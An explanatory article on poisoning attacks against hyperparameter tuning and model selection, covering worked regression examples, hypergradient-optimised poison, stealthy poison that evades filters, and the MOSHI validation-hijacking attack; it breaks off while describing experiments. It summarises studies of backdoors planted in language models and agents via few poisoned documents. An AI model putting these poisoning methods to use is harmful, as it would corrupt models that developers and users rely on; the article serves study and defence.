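# Poisoning attacks on hyperparameter tuning and validation in machine learning

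## The train, validate and tune cycle and what an attacker can reach

Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually train many candidate models under different settings, score each one on data kept out of training, then change the settings and repeat.

Poisoning means deliberately altering the data, code or feedback used to build a model, in order to change the result. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026), in *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*, observe that security researchers have focused almost exclusively on the training step and the finished model in use, and much less on the decisions in between. A tuning-stage compromise is tampering that works through those decisions, meaning the choice of settings, data or candidates.

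Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before a training run and that the run does not learn. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe them as an input to the learning procedure, whereas weights are an output. Hyperparameters can greatly affect a model's performance, so whoever controls them has considerable control over the result. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, report that automatic tuning raised the win rate of the Go program AlphaGo in games against itself from 50% to 66.5%. In another of their examples, a well-tuned logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, judged the sentiment of texts with 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% for a neural network.

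### One classifier, tuned over three rounds

Suppose a developer wants to train a neural network to sort photographs of road signs into stop signs, speed limits and a few other classes, and has 9,000 labelled photographs (the figures in this example are invented). The developer puts 6,000 of them into a training set, from which the network learns its weights. Another 1,500 form the validation set, which the developer uses to compare candidate models and choose settings. The last 1,500 form the test set, which the developer uses only after all choices are final, to estimate performance on new photographs.

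During training, the program runs photographs through the network in small groups called batches. After each batch, it shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. The learning rate sets the size of these shifts. The regularisation strength sets the size of a penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. Both are hyperparameters, and nobody knows good values for them in advance.

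In the first round the developer runs a grid search, which tries every combination of a few listed values. With three learning rates and three regularisation strengths, the developer trains nine networks, each from scratch. The best has a validation loss of 0.31 and the runner-up 0.33, so the developer keeps the best, a step called model selection. The number of runs grows quickly as hyperparameters are added, and five hyperparameters with three values each would take 243 runs.

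Early stopping also uses the validation set to set a hyperparameter, the length of training, during the run itself. The program computes the validation loss after every pass through the training photographs, stops once the loss has not improved for, say, five passes, and keeps the weights from the pass with the lowest loss.

A gap of 0.02 on 1,500 photographs may be due to chance. Cross-validation reduces the effect of chance but requires more training runs. The developer pools the 7,500 photographs outside the test set and splits them into five parts. The developer then trains each candidate five times, holding out a different part for validation each time, and averages the five losses. Nine candidates therefore take 45 runs. Each candidate's runs use every photograph once for validation and four times for training, so a poisoned photograph anywhere in the pool enters both steps.

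In the second round, the developer searches a finer grid around the best settings from the first and lowers the validation loss to 0.28. In the third, the developer adds data augmentation, code that randomly crops and brightens the training photographs to make them more varied, and the loss falls to 0.25. The loss on the test set is then 0.27. A small increase like this is normal because the lowest of many validation losses is partly due to luck, which is why Franceschi and colleagues call for a third set after tuning.

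### The cycle as a formula

Write D for the training set, V for the validation set, w for the weights and λ for one list of hyperparameter values. The search space Λ contains every list the developer is willing to try. T is the training loss, including any regularisation penalty, and S is the validation loss. The cycle is then

w∗(λ) = arg min over w of T(w, λ, D)

λ∗ = arg min over λ in Λ of S(w∗(λ), V)

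where "arg min" means the value that makes the quantity after it smallest. The first line is training: for a given λ it yields the weights w∗(λ). The second is selection: it picks the λ whose trained weights have the lowest validation loss. The developer deploys w∗(λ∗).

Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation problem, because the objective in the second line depends on the solution of the first. The developer cannot merge the two lines into one. Minimising the training loss over the regularisation strength as well would always select the weakest penalty available, because a penalty can only add to the loss. Franceschi and colleagues note that in the logistic regression example this would be 0.00001, whatever the training data. The developer therefore needs separate validation data to choose the strength, which gives the validation set influence out of proportion to its size.

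### What the final model depends on

A team with a fixed pipeline trains once, with one setting λ₀, and deploys the resulting model, w∗(λ₀), without comparing it with any others. This model depends on the training data, the training code and the setting. A tuned model depends on all of these and on several other things.

Validation data are the most obvious addition to what an attacker can reach. The developer uses them only to compare candidates, so an attacker need not change any candidate's score by much. In the road-sign example, an attacker can change which network the developer deploys, without changing either network's weights, by altering validation photographs to add 0.03 to the leader's loss and nothing to the runner-up's.

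Tuning can only select hyperparameter values from the search space Λ. If an attacker deletes the good learning rates from a configuration file, even a search that runs correctly can only select the best of the poor ones that remain.

An attacker can also target the scores that other software reports to the tuner, the program that automates the search. Bischl and colleagues describe the common design, in which the tuner proposes a setting, receives a score, stores the pair in an archive and proposes again. Grid search and random search, which draws settings at random, use the archive only at the end. Bayesian optimisation uses it throughout, fitting a statistical model to all the scores so far and picking the next trial where that model predicts a low loss or is very uncertain. With this method, one false score can change which settings the tuner tries next, as well as which one it finally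 selects.

Even the fixed pipeline depends on its training code. The notation T(w, λ, D) omits the routines that augment the photographs, group them into batches and compute the loss, but the resulting weights depend on them. Somebody who audits only the stored dataset will miss whatever those routines do to the data. Tuning multiplies the exposure because it runs the same routines for every candidate.

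Each round also depends on choices made in earlier rounds. If tampering in round one makes the wrong region of the grid look best, the developer places round two's finer grid there, and clean data in round two will not return the search to the right region.

Tuning also gives poisoned training data a second way to act. In the fixed pipeline they change only w∗(λ₀), but in the cycle they change w∗(λ) for every λ, by different amounts, and so can alter the ranking of the λ values too. Validation data can still affect the fixed pipeline if it uses early stopping, because they determine how long training lasts.

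### What attackers want

Poisoning terms vary across the literature. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "data poisoning" for cases where an adversary inserts or modifies training examples, and "model poisoning" for cases where the adversary controls the model and its parameters. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with the training procedure. A forged validation score does not clearly fit either set of terms.

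There is more agreement on attackers' goals. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) both name three. In general degradation, the attacker wants the road-sign classifier to make more mistakes for everybody. In a targeted error, the classifier reads the stop sign at one particular junction as a speed limit, and everything else works. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, the classifier might read any stop sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the attacker's goal, but each study defines an attempt in its own way.

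A backdoor in a language model can require very little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish at a trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A harder backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command, needed more poison in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). With 0.1% of the training text poisoned and an ordinary file path as the trigger, it fired at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, that fell to 1.4%.

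An attacker may also want the deployed model to be slow or power-hungry, and model selection offers an easy way to achieve this. Two candidates with nearly the same validation loss may differ widely in how long they take to process a photograph, and a developer who ranks by loss alone will not notice. An attacker who can tip the ranking, as Pajola and colleagues do with poisoned validation data, can therefore get the developer to deploy a slow or power-hungry candidate. Poisoning training can cause similar harm without influencing selection. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes "sponge" poisoning, which increases energy use by making more of a network's units active on each input, and poisoning that increases the resources needed for training itself.

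### Who can reach what

NIST lists six capabilities that an attacker may have: control of training data, the model, test inputs or source code; the ability to query the model; and a limit on whether the attacker also controls labels. The list omits control of validation data and of the scores that a tuner receives. The table sorts attackers by position instead, since a position usually brings several capabilities.

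| Position | What the attacker can change | Part of the cycle affected | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The supplied examples, often with their labels | D; also V if the developer splits one pool | The developer may filter or relabel |
| Dataset publisher | A whole dataset, including its ready-made split | D and V | No control over the victim's code or settings |
| Library author | Augmentation, batching, loss, scoring or tuning code; default ranges | Training step, Λ, reported scores | Code review; no direct hold on the data |
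| Federated client | Its own data, the updates it sends, any scores it reports | Weights and scores | Other clients' contributions dilute its own |
| Service provider | Training code and weights; the choice of candidate, if the customer delegates it | Almost everything | The customer can test the returned model |
| Insider | Whatever the person's permissions cover | Any part | Access limits, review and logs |

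A data supplier does not need a contract with the victim. Zhao and colleagues list web scraping, open datasets and outside vendors as ways in. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines comments planted on web pages and estimates a 0.13% chance that a targeted page carries its poison into the final training text. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the training text would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which a script could make far more easily than a person. Suppliers who cannot set the labels can use clean-label poisoning, which changes an example slightly while leaving its correct label correct. Where developers select the most useful-looking records from a larger pool, a supplier can write records that are likely to be selected. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (2026) studies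 an attacker who can do only this.

Pajola and colleagues point out that many projects reuse the fixed training and validation splits on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face. A dataset publisher who altered one validation file could therefore bias selection in hundreds of projects.

In federated learning, many clients train on their own data and send model updates to a server that combines them. The server normally has no access to the data behind an update, and if it also tunes hyperparameters using scores that the clients compute, it has to trust those scores as well.

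Among outside attackers, service providers have the most access to the cycle. *Moshi Moshi?* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Pajola and colleagues, describes customers who hand over their data and leave both training and model selection to the provider. These customers check the returned model only by measuring its accuracy. Cinà and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense for a provider to degrade the model's general performance, because the customer would notice. Measuring accuracy would not reveal a backdoor or a model made to run slowly.

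An attacker's knowledge is separate from its position in the cycle. A white-box attacker can see the victim's actual models, while a black-box attacker cannot and often trains substitute models, hoping that the attack carries over. Each study sets its own boundary between the two. For example, the black-box attacker of Pajola and colleagues still knows which network designs the victim is comparing, which is much more than a stranger posting web comments would know.

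The cycle also helps the defender. A developer with a fixed pipeline cannot adjust it to counter poisoned data, but one who tunes can, for instance by raising the regularisation strength until a few bad examples have little influence. How well this works depends on the data used to guide the tuning, so many defences assume a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the defender believes to be clean. Even a clean trusted set may not help against a backdoor, because validation examples without the trigger give a backdoored candidate no worse a score than one without a backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

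## Poisoned training data when the victim re-tunes regularisation

Early designers of poisoning attacks chose one regularisation strength, held it fixed and searched for the poisoned data that did the most harm, so the defender could not raise the strength in response. In 2015 Xiao, Biggio and colleagues attacked several regularised linear classifiers in this way and found all of them very vulnerable.

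A developer would normally tune again after the training data changed. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) therefore let the defender re-learn the regularisation strength on a small trusted validation set while the attacker optimises the poisoned data. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to neural networks and to training sets about ten times as large.

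In both papers, the attacker supplies training data and wants to degrade the model's overall performance. The attacker chooses the content and labels of some training examples and can see the clean training data, the validation set, the model and the loss, but cannot alter the validation set.

### A model with one weight

Ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalises large weights, is simple enough to poison by hand. Let the model have a single weight w and predict y as w times x. Training minimises the sum of squared errors plus λw², where λ now stands for the regularisation strength alone. The minimum has an exact formula:

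w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

Suppose the training set holds ten clean points, all at x = 1 and y = 1. Without regularisation, w is 10/10 = 1, the correct value. An attacker then adds one point at (3, 9), which raises Σxy to 37 and Σx² to 19. The weight w almost doubles, to 37/19, or about 1.95. The single point has this much influence because, at x = 3, it adds nine times as much to Σx² as a clean point does.

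The defender now re-tunes on trusted validation points, which also lie at (1, 1). The validation loss is lowest at w = 1, which the defender reaches with λ = 18, since 37/(19 + 18) = 1. With two poison points, w without regularisation rises to 64/28, or 2.29, and the defender needs λ = 36 to return it to 1. Each further poison point at (3, 9) raises the required λ by another 18.

This repair fails if the validation data contain the same mix of clean and poison points as the training data. The validation loss is then lowest at w = 1.95, the value that unregularised training gives, so the tuner chooses λ = 0. Cross-validation on a poisoned pool fails the same way, because a random split puts about the same share of poison in each part, and candidates that fit more of the poison score better. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that cross-validation would waste the trusted data.

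Even clean validation data cannot undo every attack. A poison point at (3, −3) changes the sums to 1 and 19 and pulls w down to 0.05. Raising λ would only pull w closer to zero, and a full repair would need λ = −18, but a penalty cannot be negative. With two such points, w falls to −0.29. The tuner then picks the largest λ available, which leaves w near zero and the model's predictions close to zero.

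At λ = 0 the points (3, 9) and (3, −3) do equal damage because each moves w by 18/19. An attacker who assumes a fixed λ has no reason to prefer one over the other, but one who expects the defender to re-tune will choose (3, −3).

### The minimax problem

To write down this contest, add P, the set of poison points, to the notation for the tuning cycle. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues pose the problem as

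min over λ in Λ, max over P in Φ of S(w∗(λ, P), V)

where w∗(λ, P) = arg min over w of T(w, λ, D ∪ P)

Φ is the set of points the attacker may use, for example images with pixel values between 0 and 1. In the first line, the attacker chooses P to raise the validation loss S and the defender chooses λ to lower it, which makes this a minimax problem. The second line represents training on the clean and poisoned data together. Earlier attacks maximised the loss over P but left out the defender's minimisation over λ.

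Taken literally, the formula means that the defender chooses λ first and the attacker responds to it, and the 2021 paper does assume that the attacker knows λ. A real defender tunes after the poison has arrived, which can only help, because the best λ for one known set of poison points is never worse than a λ chosen to cover every possible set. In this respect, the formula puts the defender in a worse position than practice would.

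### Hypergradients and reverse-mode differentiation

Grid search cannot solve this problem, because the attacker adjusts as many as 1,075,200 pixel values at once in the largest experiments. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use hypergradients instead. A hypergradient is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to a value not learned during training, here λ or one pixel of a poison image. It shows whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss.

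λ and P affect the validation loss only through the trained weights, so the chain rule splits the hypergradient into two factors: how the loss changes with the weights, and how the trained weights change with λ or P. The first is an ordinary gradient, but the second is harder to compute because it measures how the result of a whole training run would change if λ or P were slightly different.

An exact answer exists for a run that has fully converged. The gradient of the training loss is then zero, and it must stay zero after a small change in λ. Solving for the change in the weights gives

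dS/dλ = −(∇λ∇w T)ᵀ (∇²w T)⁻¹ ∇w S

The Hessian matrix ∇²w T holds the second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of weights. The larger network in the 2023 experiments has 198,785 weights, so its Hessian has about 40 billion entries and is impractical to invert directly. Other methods avoid the inversion but still need training to converge.

Reverse-mode differentiation avoids both requirements by working backwards through a short training run:

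1. Train for a set number of steps and store the weights after each one.
2. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final weights. Call it a.
3. Take the last training step. Work out how a small change in λ, or in a poison pixel, would have altered the weights in that step alone, multiply by a, and add the result to a running total.
4. Multiply a by (I − η∇²w T), where I is the identity matrix and η the learning rate. The result is the sensitivity of the validation loss to the weights one step earlier.
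5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier training step. At the start of the run, the running totals are the hypergradients.

Step 4 needs only the product of the Hessian and a vector, which software can compute without building the matrix. For 800 training steps of the larger network, the stored weights come to about 159 million numbers. Forward-mode differentiation avoids this storage by computing hypergradients while training runs, but the computing resources it needs grow with the number of pixels and hyperparameters to adjust.

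The ridge example illustrates the procedure with the ten clean points, one poison point at (3, 9) and λ = 0. Halving the training loss leaves its minimum unchanged and gives a gradient of 19w − 37. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05, the first step gives w = 1.85 and the second gives w = 1.9425, close to the fully trained value of 1.947. If the validation loss is (w − 1)²/2, its gradient after the second step is a = 0.9425.

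The backward pass starts at the second training step, where a small increase in λ would have lowered the new weight by 0.05 × 1.85 = 0.0925 times that increase. Multiplying −0.0925 by a gives −0.087. Carrying a back one step multiplies it by 1 − 0.05 × 19, leaving 0.047. In the first training step w was 0, so λ had no effect there and the total stays at −0.087. The exact hypergradient after full training is −0.097, so the two-step estimate has the right sign and about 90% of the size. The negative sign means that the defender should raise λ.

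With the poison point's y value fixed at 9, the same backward pass gives a derivative of −0.078 with respect to its x value. The attacker wants a higher loss, so they move x down from 3. The most damaging x value is about 2.24, where w reaches 2.01.

After each backward pass, the algorithm of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues moves the poison up its hypergradient and λ down its hypergradient, clips both to their permitted ranges, and retrains the model from fresh weights. It repeats this 120 to 180 times for each batch of poison. The poison images start as copies of training images with their labels flipped, and the algorithm then changes only their pixels.

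### What happened on image data

In the 2021 experiments, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained logistic regression on only 512 examples and tuned on 171. The tasks were to tell handwritten 0s from 8s in the MNIST dataset, T-shirts from pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, and dogs from fish in ImageNet. Poison replaced up to 85 training examples, or 16.6%. Test error rose substantially when the regularisation strength was fixed at a very small value or at one tuned beforehand on clean data. It rose much less when the strength was learned, and stopped rising at higher poison fractions.

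The 2023 experiments used 5,000 training images per task and replaced up to 1,750 of them, or 35%. The tasks were again 0s against 8s, then trousers against pullovers in Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes against frogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The trusted validation set had 500 images, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked logistic regression and neural networks with two hidden layers, and averaged every result over ten random splits of the data. They computed a separate attack for each fixed strength, so the comparison does not rest on poison designed for some other setting. They plot test errors as curves, and for logistic regression the curves have this pattern:

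| Regularisation strength | Test error without poison | Test error as poison rises to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises substantially |
| Fixed, tuned beforehand on clean data | Low | Rises substantially |
| Fixed at a very large value | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Re-learned on trusted validation data | About as low as with none | Rises moderately; close to the very large value at high fractions |

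The very large regularisation strength was 1,000 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10, where the penalty is half the strength times the sum of squared weights. Always using this value would make the model robust under attack but less accurate on clean data. Re-tuning avoids most of that loss in accuracy because the strength stays low until the training data is poisoned.

The learned regularisation strength grew with the poison fraction, as it does in the ridge example, and then levelled off. Without regularisation, the poison enlarged the weights, much as the point at (3, 9) does, and a penalty on large weights can reduce this kind of damage. The error still rose somewhat, perhaps because a single λ in the logistic regression on MNIST shrinks all 784 pixel weights together, including those that the poison did not affect. The ridge example has only one weight, so λ can correct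 it exactly.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same link between damage and regularisation strength in a smaller demonstration with 16 artificial points per class. They moved a single poison point around the plane and re-tuned λ at each position. The learned λ was highest where the point did the most harm to an unregularised classifier.

Regularisation reduced the damage even more for the neural networks than for logistic regression. The researchers attribute this to the extra freedom a flexible model gives the attacker. They also tried a separate regularisation strength for each layer, which gave nearly the same test error as a single one. The learned strengths for the second hidden layer and the output layer rose faster at first than the strength for the first layer, which suggests that the attack affected the later layers more. The difference between layers shrank at high poison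 fractions.

L1 regularisation, which penalises the weights' absolute values instead of their squares, gave similar protection. This matters for the dispute with Xiao and colleagues because L1 does not by itself make training stable against changes in single examples. The benefit seems to come largely from choosing the regularisation strength on trusted data.

A larger validation set did not always help. Without regularisation, larger sets raised the test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. With a learned λ, smaller sets gave lower error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but larger sets gave lower error on CIFAR-10. This is because the attacker is assumed to see the validation set. If it contains only a few images, the attacker may find poison that works well on those images but poorly on others. More images help the defender tune, but they also help the attacker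 find poison that generalises. Enlarging the validation set would probably help the defender more if it were kept secret, though these experiments do not test that.

The 2021 paper advises organisations that train on untrusted data to re-tune regularly. Keeping a record of the chosen regularisation strengths might also help them notice an attack with little extra work, since a sudden jump after a new delivery of data would fit the pattern in these experiments. Neither paper tests this as a detection method, and a harmless change in the data could also cause a jump.

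### Were the fixed-strength studies too pessimistic?

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that studies with a fixed λ gave an "overly pessimistic" view of robustness. Their experiments support this well for a defender with clean validation data. Models with λ tuned beforehand on clean data did much worse under attack than models with λ re-learned, on every dataset and with both penalties. Tuning λ beforehand resembles the setting of Xiao and colleagues.

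Many developers have no validation data they can vouch for, and instead split one pool of collected examples, poison included, into training and validation sets. The experiments do not cover this case, because their cross-validated λ comes from clean data. The ridge example suggests that such a developer would choose too little regularisation and be about as exposed as the older studies predicted. The conclusion therefore depends on having a trusted validation set, and a later section discusses how clean that set must be.

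The assumption that the attacker is perfectly informed makes the absolute errors too high, but it gives no clear reason to doubt that re-tuning helps. Real attackers rarely know the clean training data, the model and the validation set all at once, so they should do less damage than the curves indicate, whether λ is fixed or learned.

Hypergradient steps find poison points that no small change can improve, but a very different set might do more harm. The attack also optimises the points in batches of 350 images, freezing each batch before starting the next, and never revisits the labels. These limits apply with a fixed λ too, but the attacker's task is harder when λ changes during the search, so some of the apparent benefit of re-tuning may come from a weaker attack. The true worst-case error with a learned λ could therefore be higher than the measured error. The defender's search is also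 imperfect. At high poison fractions, the neural networks with a learned λ did slightly worse than those with the very large fixed value, which the researchers attributed to a poor local solution for λ.

*Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports that existing attacks aimed at general degradation remain relatively ineffective against modern models, and that they begin to work only once the share of poisoned data passes a threshold, which can be computed for each model. This suggests that an attacker who can supply only a few examples may achieve little, even against a developer who never re-tunes.

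None of this carries over to backdoors, which clean validation examples do not reveal.

### Stealthy poison in regression

A defender without a trusted set can try to remove the poison before training, usually by discarding the examples that fit the model worst. This assumes that poisoned examples stand out. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this assumption in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (January 2026), using poison designed to look ordinary on models that predict numbers.

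Their attacker maximises α times the validation error minus (1 − α) times the risk of detection. At α = 1 the attacker considers only damage, and at α = 0.1 it mainly tries to avoid detection. To measure the risk, the attacker fits a line to the clean data and shifts copies of it up and down by the size of a typical error. The risk is low for poison points near one of the shifted lines, because many clean points are at least as far from the original line. Each term also needs rescaling. Without it, the detection term dominated, and a small change in α shifted the poison from obvious outliers to ordinary-looking points.

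Poison points that resemble clean data each have less effect on the model. In the ridge example, suppose that honest y values typically vary by 0.3. Eight poison points at (1, 0.7) would not look suspicious beside the ten clean ones, but together they would lower w only to 0.87, whereas the single point at (3, 9) moved it by 0.95. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically insert many such points where training data come from sensors, since many devices share a supplier and therefore a vulnerability.

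They tested poison fractions up to 45% on four datasets: interest rates on 3,361 loans, 1,599 heart disease records, 253 Boston house prices and 9,868 readings of household energy use. The victim models were linear regression on all four datasets and neural networks on the first two. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence. They ran the attack against three established defences: TRIM, which repeatedly retrains on the subset of points with the lowest loss; SEVER, which removes points with unusual gradients; and Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight.

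When the attack prioritised stealth, most of the defences produced models with higher test error than no defence. Even against the attack that ignored stealth, some defences helped only at low poison fractions, for example below 15%, and did harm above that. The neural networks had larger errors than linear regression, and on the loan data the defences generally protected them less well.

Part of the harm may come from the removal quota that some defences need, which the researchers set at 40% of the points whatever the true share of poison. At 10% poison, such a defence must discard at least three clean points for each poisoned one. But the quota cannot be the whole explanation. In an artificial example where TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points, it began to miss some at a poison fraction of about 24%.

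The ridge example has a similar breaking point. With three poison points at (3, 9) and no regularisation, w is 2.46, and the squared error is 2.13 on each clean point and 2.63 on each poison point. A fourth poison point raises w to 2.57, and the error becomes larger on each clean point (2.45) than on each poison point (1.70). With 29% of the data poisoned, a defence that discards the worst-fitting points would then discard clean points first. Carnerero Cano (2024), in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, calls the number of poison points needed to reach this crossover the model's "poisonability". A trusted validation set would still work here, since λ = 72 brings w back to 1.

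The 2026 paper introduces BayesClean, a defence that needs neither a trusted set nor a removal quota. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a margin of uncertainty for each prediction, and discards points that lie too far outside that margin. Poisoned points that are inconsistent with the clean data widen the margin, so the cut-off adjusts to the attack. BayesClean roughly matched the other defences at low poison fractions and outperformed most of them once the fraction exceeded 20% to 30%, including against stealthy poison.

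One competing method, DUTI, uses a small set of trusted data to find the training points most responsible for errors on that set. It also did well, except on the Boston house prices dataset, where its trusted set had only eight items.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested all the stealthy attacks on models with λ fixed at 0. Cross-validation on clean data had chosen almost no regularisation for these datasets, so they dropped the penalty. In 2021 and 2023, the same group had criticised keeping λ fixed. The results show that several filters fail against stealthy poison, but not how much a defender could recover by re-tuning λ on trusted data after the attack. That would depend on which way the poison moves the weights. The eight points at (1, 0.7) lower w, so a larger λ would make their damage worse. Eight equally inconspicuous points at (1, 1.3) would raise w to 1.13, and λ = 2.4 would completely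 undo that increase.

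## Poisoned validation data that change which model is chosen

Re-tuning on trusted validation data works only while an attacker cannot alter those data. In a model selection hijacking (MOSHI) attack, the attacker alters only the validation data. Every candidate trains normally on clean data and the developer's selection code runs correctly, but crafted validation samples give a worse candidate the lowest loss. The developer then deploys that candidate, whose weights show no trace of tampering.

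In a 2023/24 University of Padua thesis, *Model Selection Hijacking Attack*, Petrucci used the method to select models with high energy consumption and reported success rates of up to 98.6% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The February 2025 preprint *Moshi Moshi?* added speech recognition and other kinds of harm. The version that Pajola and colleagues presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026 is shorter and omits the preprint's headline averages.

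### How few crafted samples reverse a ranking

In the road-sign example, network A had a validation loss of 0.31 and network B 0.33, which puts A ahead by 0.02. Suppose an attacker replaces a share q of the validation photographs, picked at random, with crafted ones on which B's loss is 0.20 lower than A's. A's lead becomes

(1 − q) × 0.02 − q × 0.20

This is negative once q exceeds 0.02/0.22, or about 9%. In a validation set of 1,500 photographs, 137 crafted ones are enough.

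If each crafted photograph favours B by 2.00 instead, the attacker needs only 15. Such large differences are possible because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a network that gives that label a 0.1% chance has a loss of 6.9 on that photograph. The attacker must replace more photographs if A has a wider lead on the clean set. If A led by 0.20, the attacker would have to replace half the set with photographs of the original strength. In a full grid, B must also beat every other candidate, which is easier if B already ranks near the top.

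The absolute size of the losses on crafted photographs affects how suspicious the results look, but not the ranking. Suppose a tenth of the validation set is crafted. If A's loss on the crafted photographs is 2.50 and B's is 2.30, their validation losses rise to 0.529 and 0.527, and the developer may wonder why both went up so much. If the losses on the crafted photographs are instead 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B, the validation losses are 0.324 and 0.322, which look quite normal.

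Close rankings are fragile even without an attacker. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, could change the top model. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), two image classifiers scored 46.5% and 45.9% on noisy validation labels but 65.8% and 69.9% on the correct ones, so a developer with only the noisy labels would have picked the worse classifier.

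Random errors in validation data do not always change which model is chosen. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that even a small validation set with noisy labels is reliable enough for model selection. Its guarantee covers validation examples drawn at random, whereas a MOSHI attacker designs each sample to affect how the models are ranked.

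### Hijack metrics and the sample generator

The attacker first picks a hijack metric, which is any measurable property of a candidate that the attacker wants to be high in the deployed model. *Moshi Moshi?* uses four:

- Generalisation error is the candidate's loss on the original validation set.
- Latency is the time the candidate takes to process a set of inputs.
- Energy is the consumption that a simulator of specialised chips estimates.
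- Active neurons, which the researchers call the ℓ0 norm, is the average number of units with non-zero output. Some chips save energy by skipping zeros, so more active units mean higher consumption.

The attacker then trains a variational autoencoder to generate the validation samples. Its encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder network rebuilds the image from them. After training, the attacker feeds random numbers to the decoder to get new images. This version also takes a class label as input, so each new image comes with a label.

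An ordinary variational autoencoder minimises the sum of two terms. One measures how badly the rebuilt images match the originals. The other keeps the encoder's numbers close to a standard normal distribution, so that random numbers decode into plausible images. Call their sum R. MOSHI adds a hijack term H:

H = average over all candidates c of α_c × L_c

α_c = (m_max − m_c) / (m_max − m_min)

Here L_c is candidate c's loss on the generated samples, m_c is its hijack metric, and m_max and m_min are the highest and lowest values of that metric in the grid. If three networks take 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds per image, their weights α are 1, 0.5 and 0. To raise H, the generator must produce samples on which the two faster networks do badly. The researchers expect this to leave the slowest network with the lowest loss.

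### Whether the generator maximises the hijack term

The full training loss is (R − H)². *Moshi Moshi?* describes minimising it as a way to lower R and raise H, but this holds only while H is smaller than R, because the loss is smallest when the two are equal.

Suppose R is 5 and H is 2, so the loss, (R − H)², is 9. Gradient steps then lower R and raise H, as intended. If both reach 3, the loss is at its minimum of zero. If H overshoots to 4 while R stays at 3, the next steps lower H and raise R, which weakens the hijacking and makes the images worse. The generator therefore learns to make H match R. Minimising R − H without the square would raise H, but training might never converge, because the candidates' losses have no upper limit.

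This may explain why the preprint's generated images bore little or no resemblance to real ones, and why the reconstruction error and H followed the same trend during training. The researchers attribute both to a conflict between the two terms. The squared loss would also link the terms, since it can be near zero only when R and H are nearly equal.

A second weakness of H is that it does not depend on the favoured candidate's loss, because that candidate has α = 0. With the three networks above, losses of 4, 3 and 1 on the generated samples give H = (4 + 1.5 + 0)/3, or 1.83, and the slowest network ranks first. Losses of 4, 3 and 6 give the same H, but the slowest network ranks last. An attacker who wanted a particular ranking would do better to subtract the favoured candidate's loss from H.

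### The experiments

*Moshi Moshi?* tests the attack on three classification tasks, each with its own grid of candidates:

| Dataset | Type of network | Depth | Units per layer | Learning rates | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Fully connected | 1 to 10 layers | 32, 64, 128 | Six, from 0.0001 to 0.05 | 180 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | DenseNet | 2 to 8 blocks | 128, 256, 512 in one layer | 0.001, 0.005 | 42 |
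| Speech Commands, one-second recordings of 35 commands | Convolutional | 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers | 128, 256 in one layer | 0.001, 0.005 | 16 |

The researchers attacked each full grid, then smaller grids in which they fixed the learning rate, or both the learning rate and the number of units. The smallest grids had 10, 7 and 4 candidates. Crafted samples replaced either the whole validation set (full substitution) or 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of it (partial substitution).

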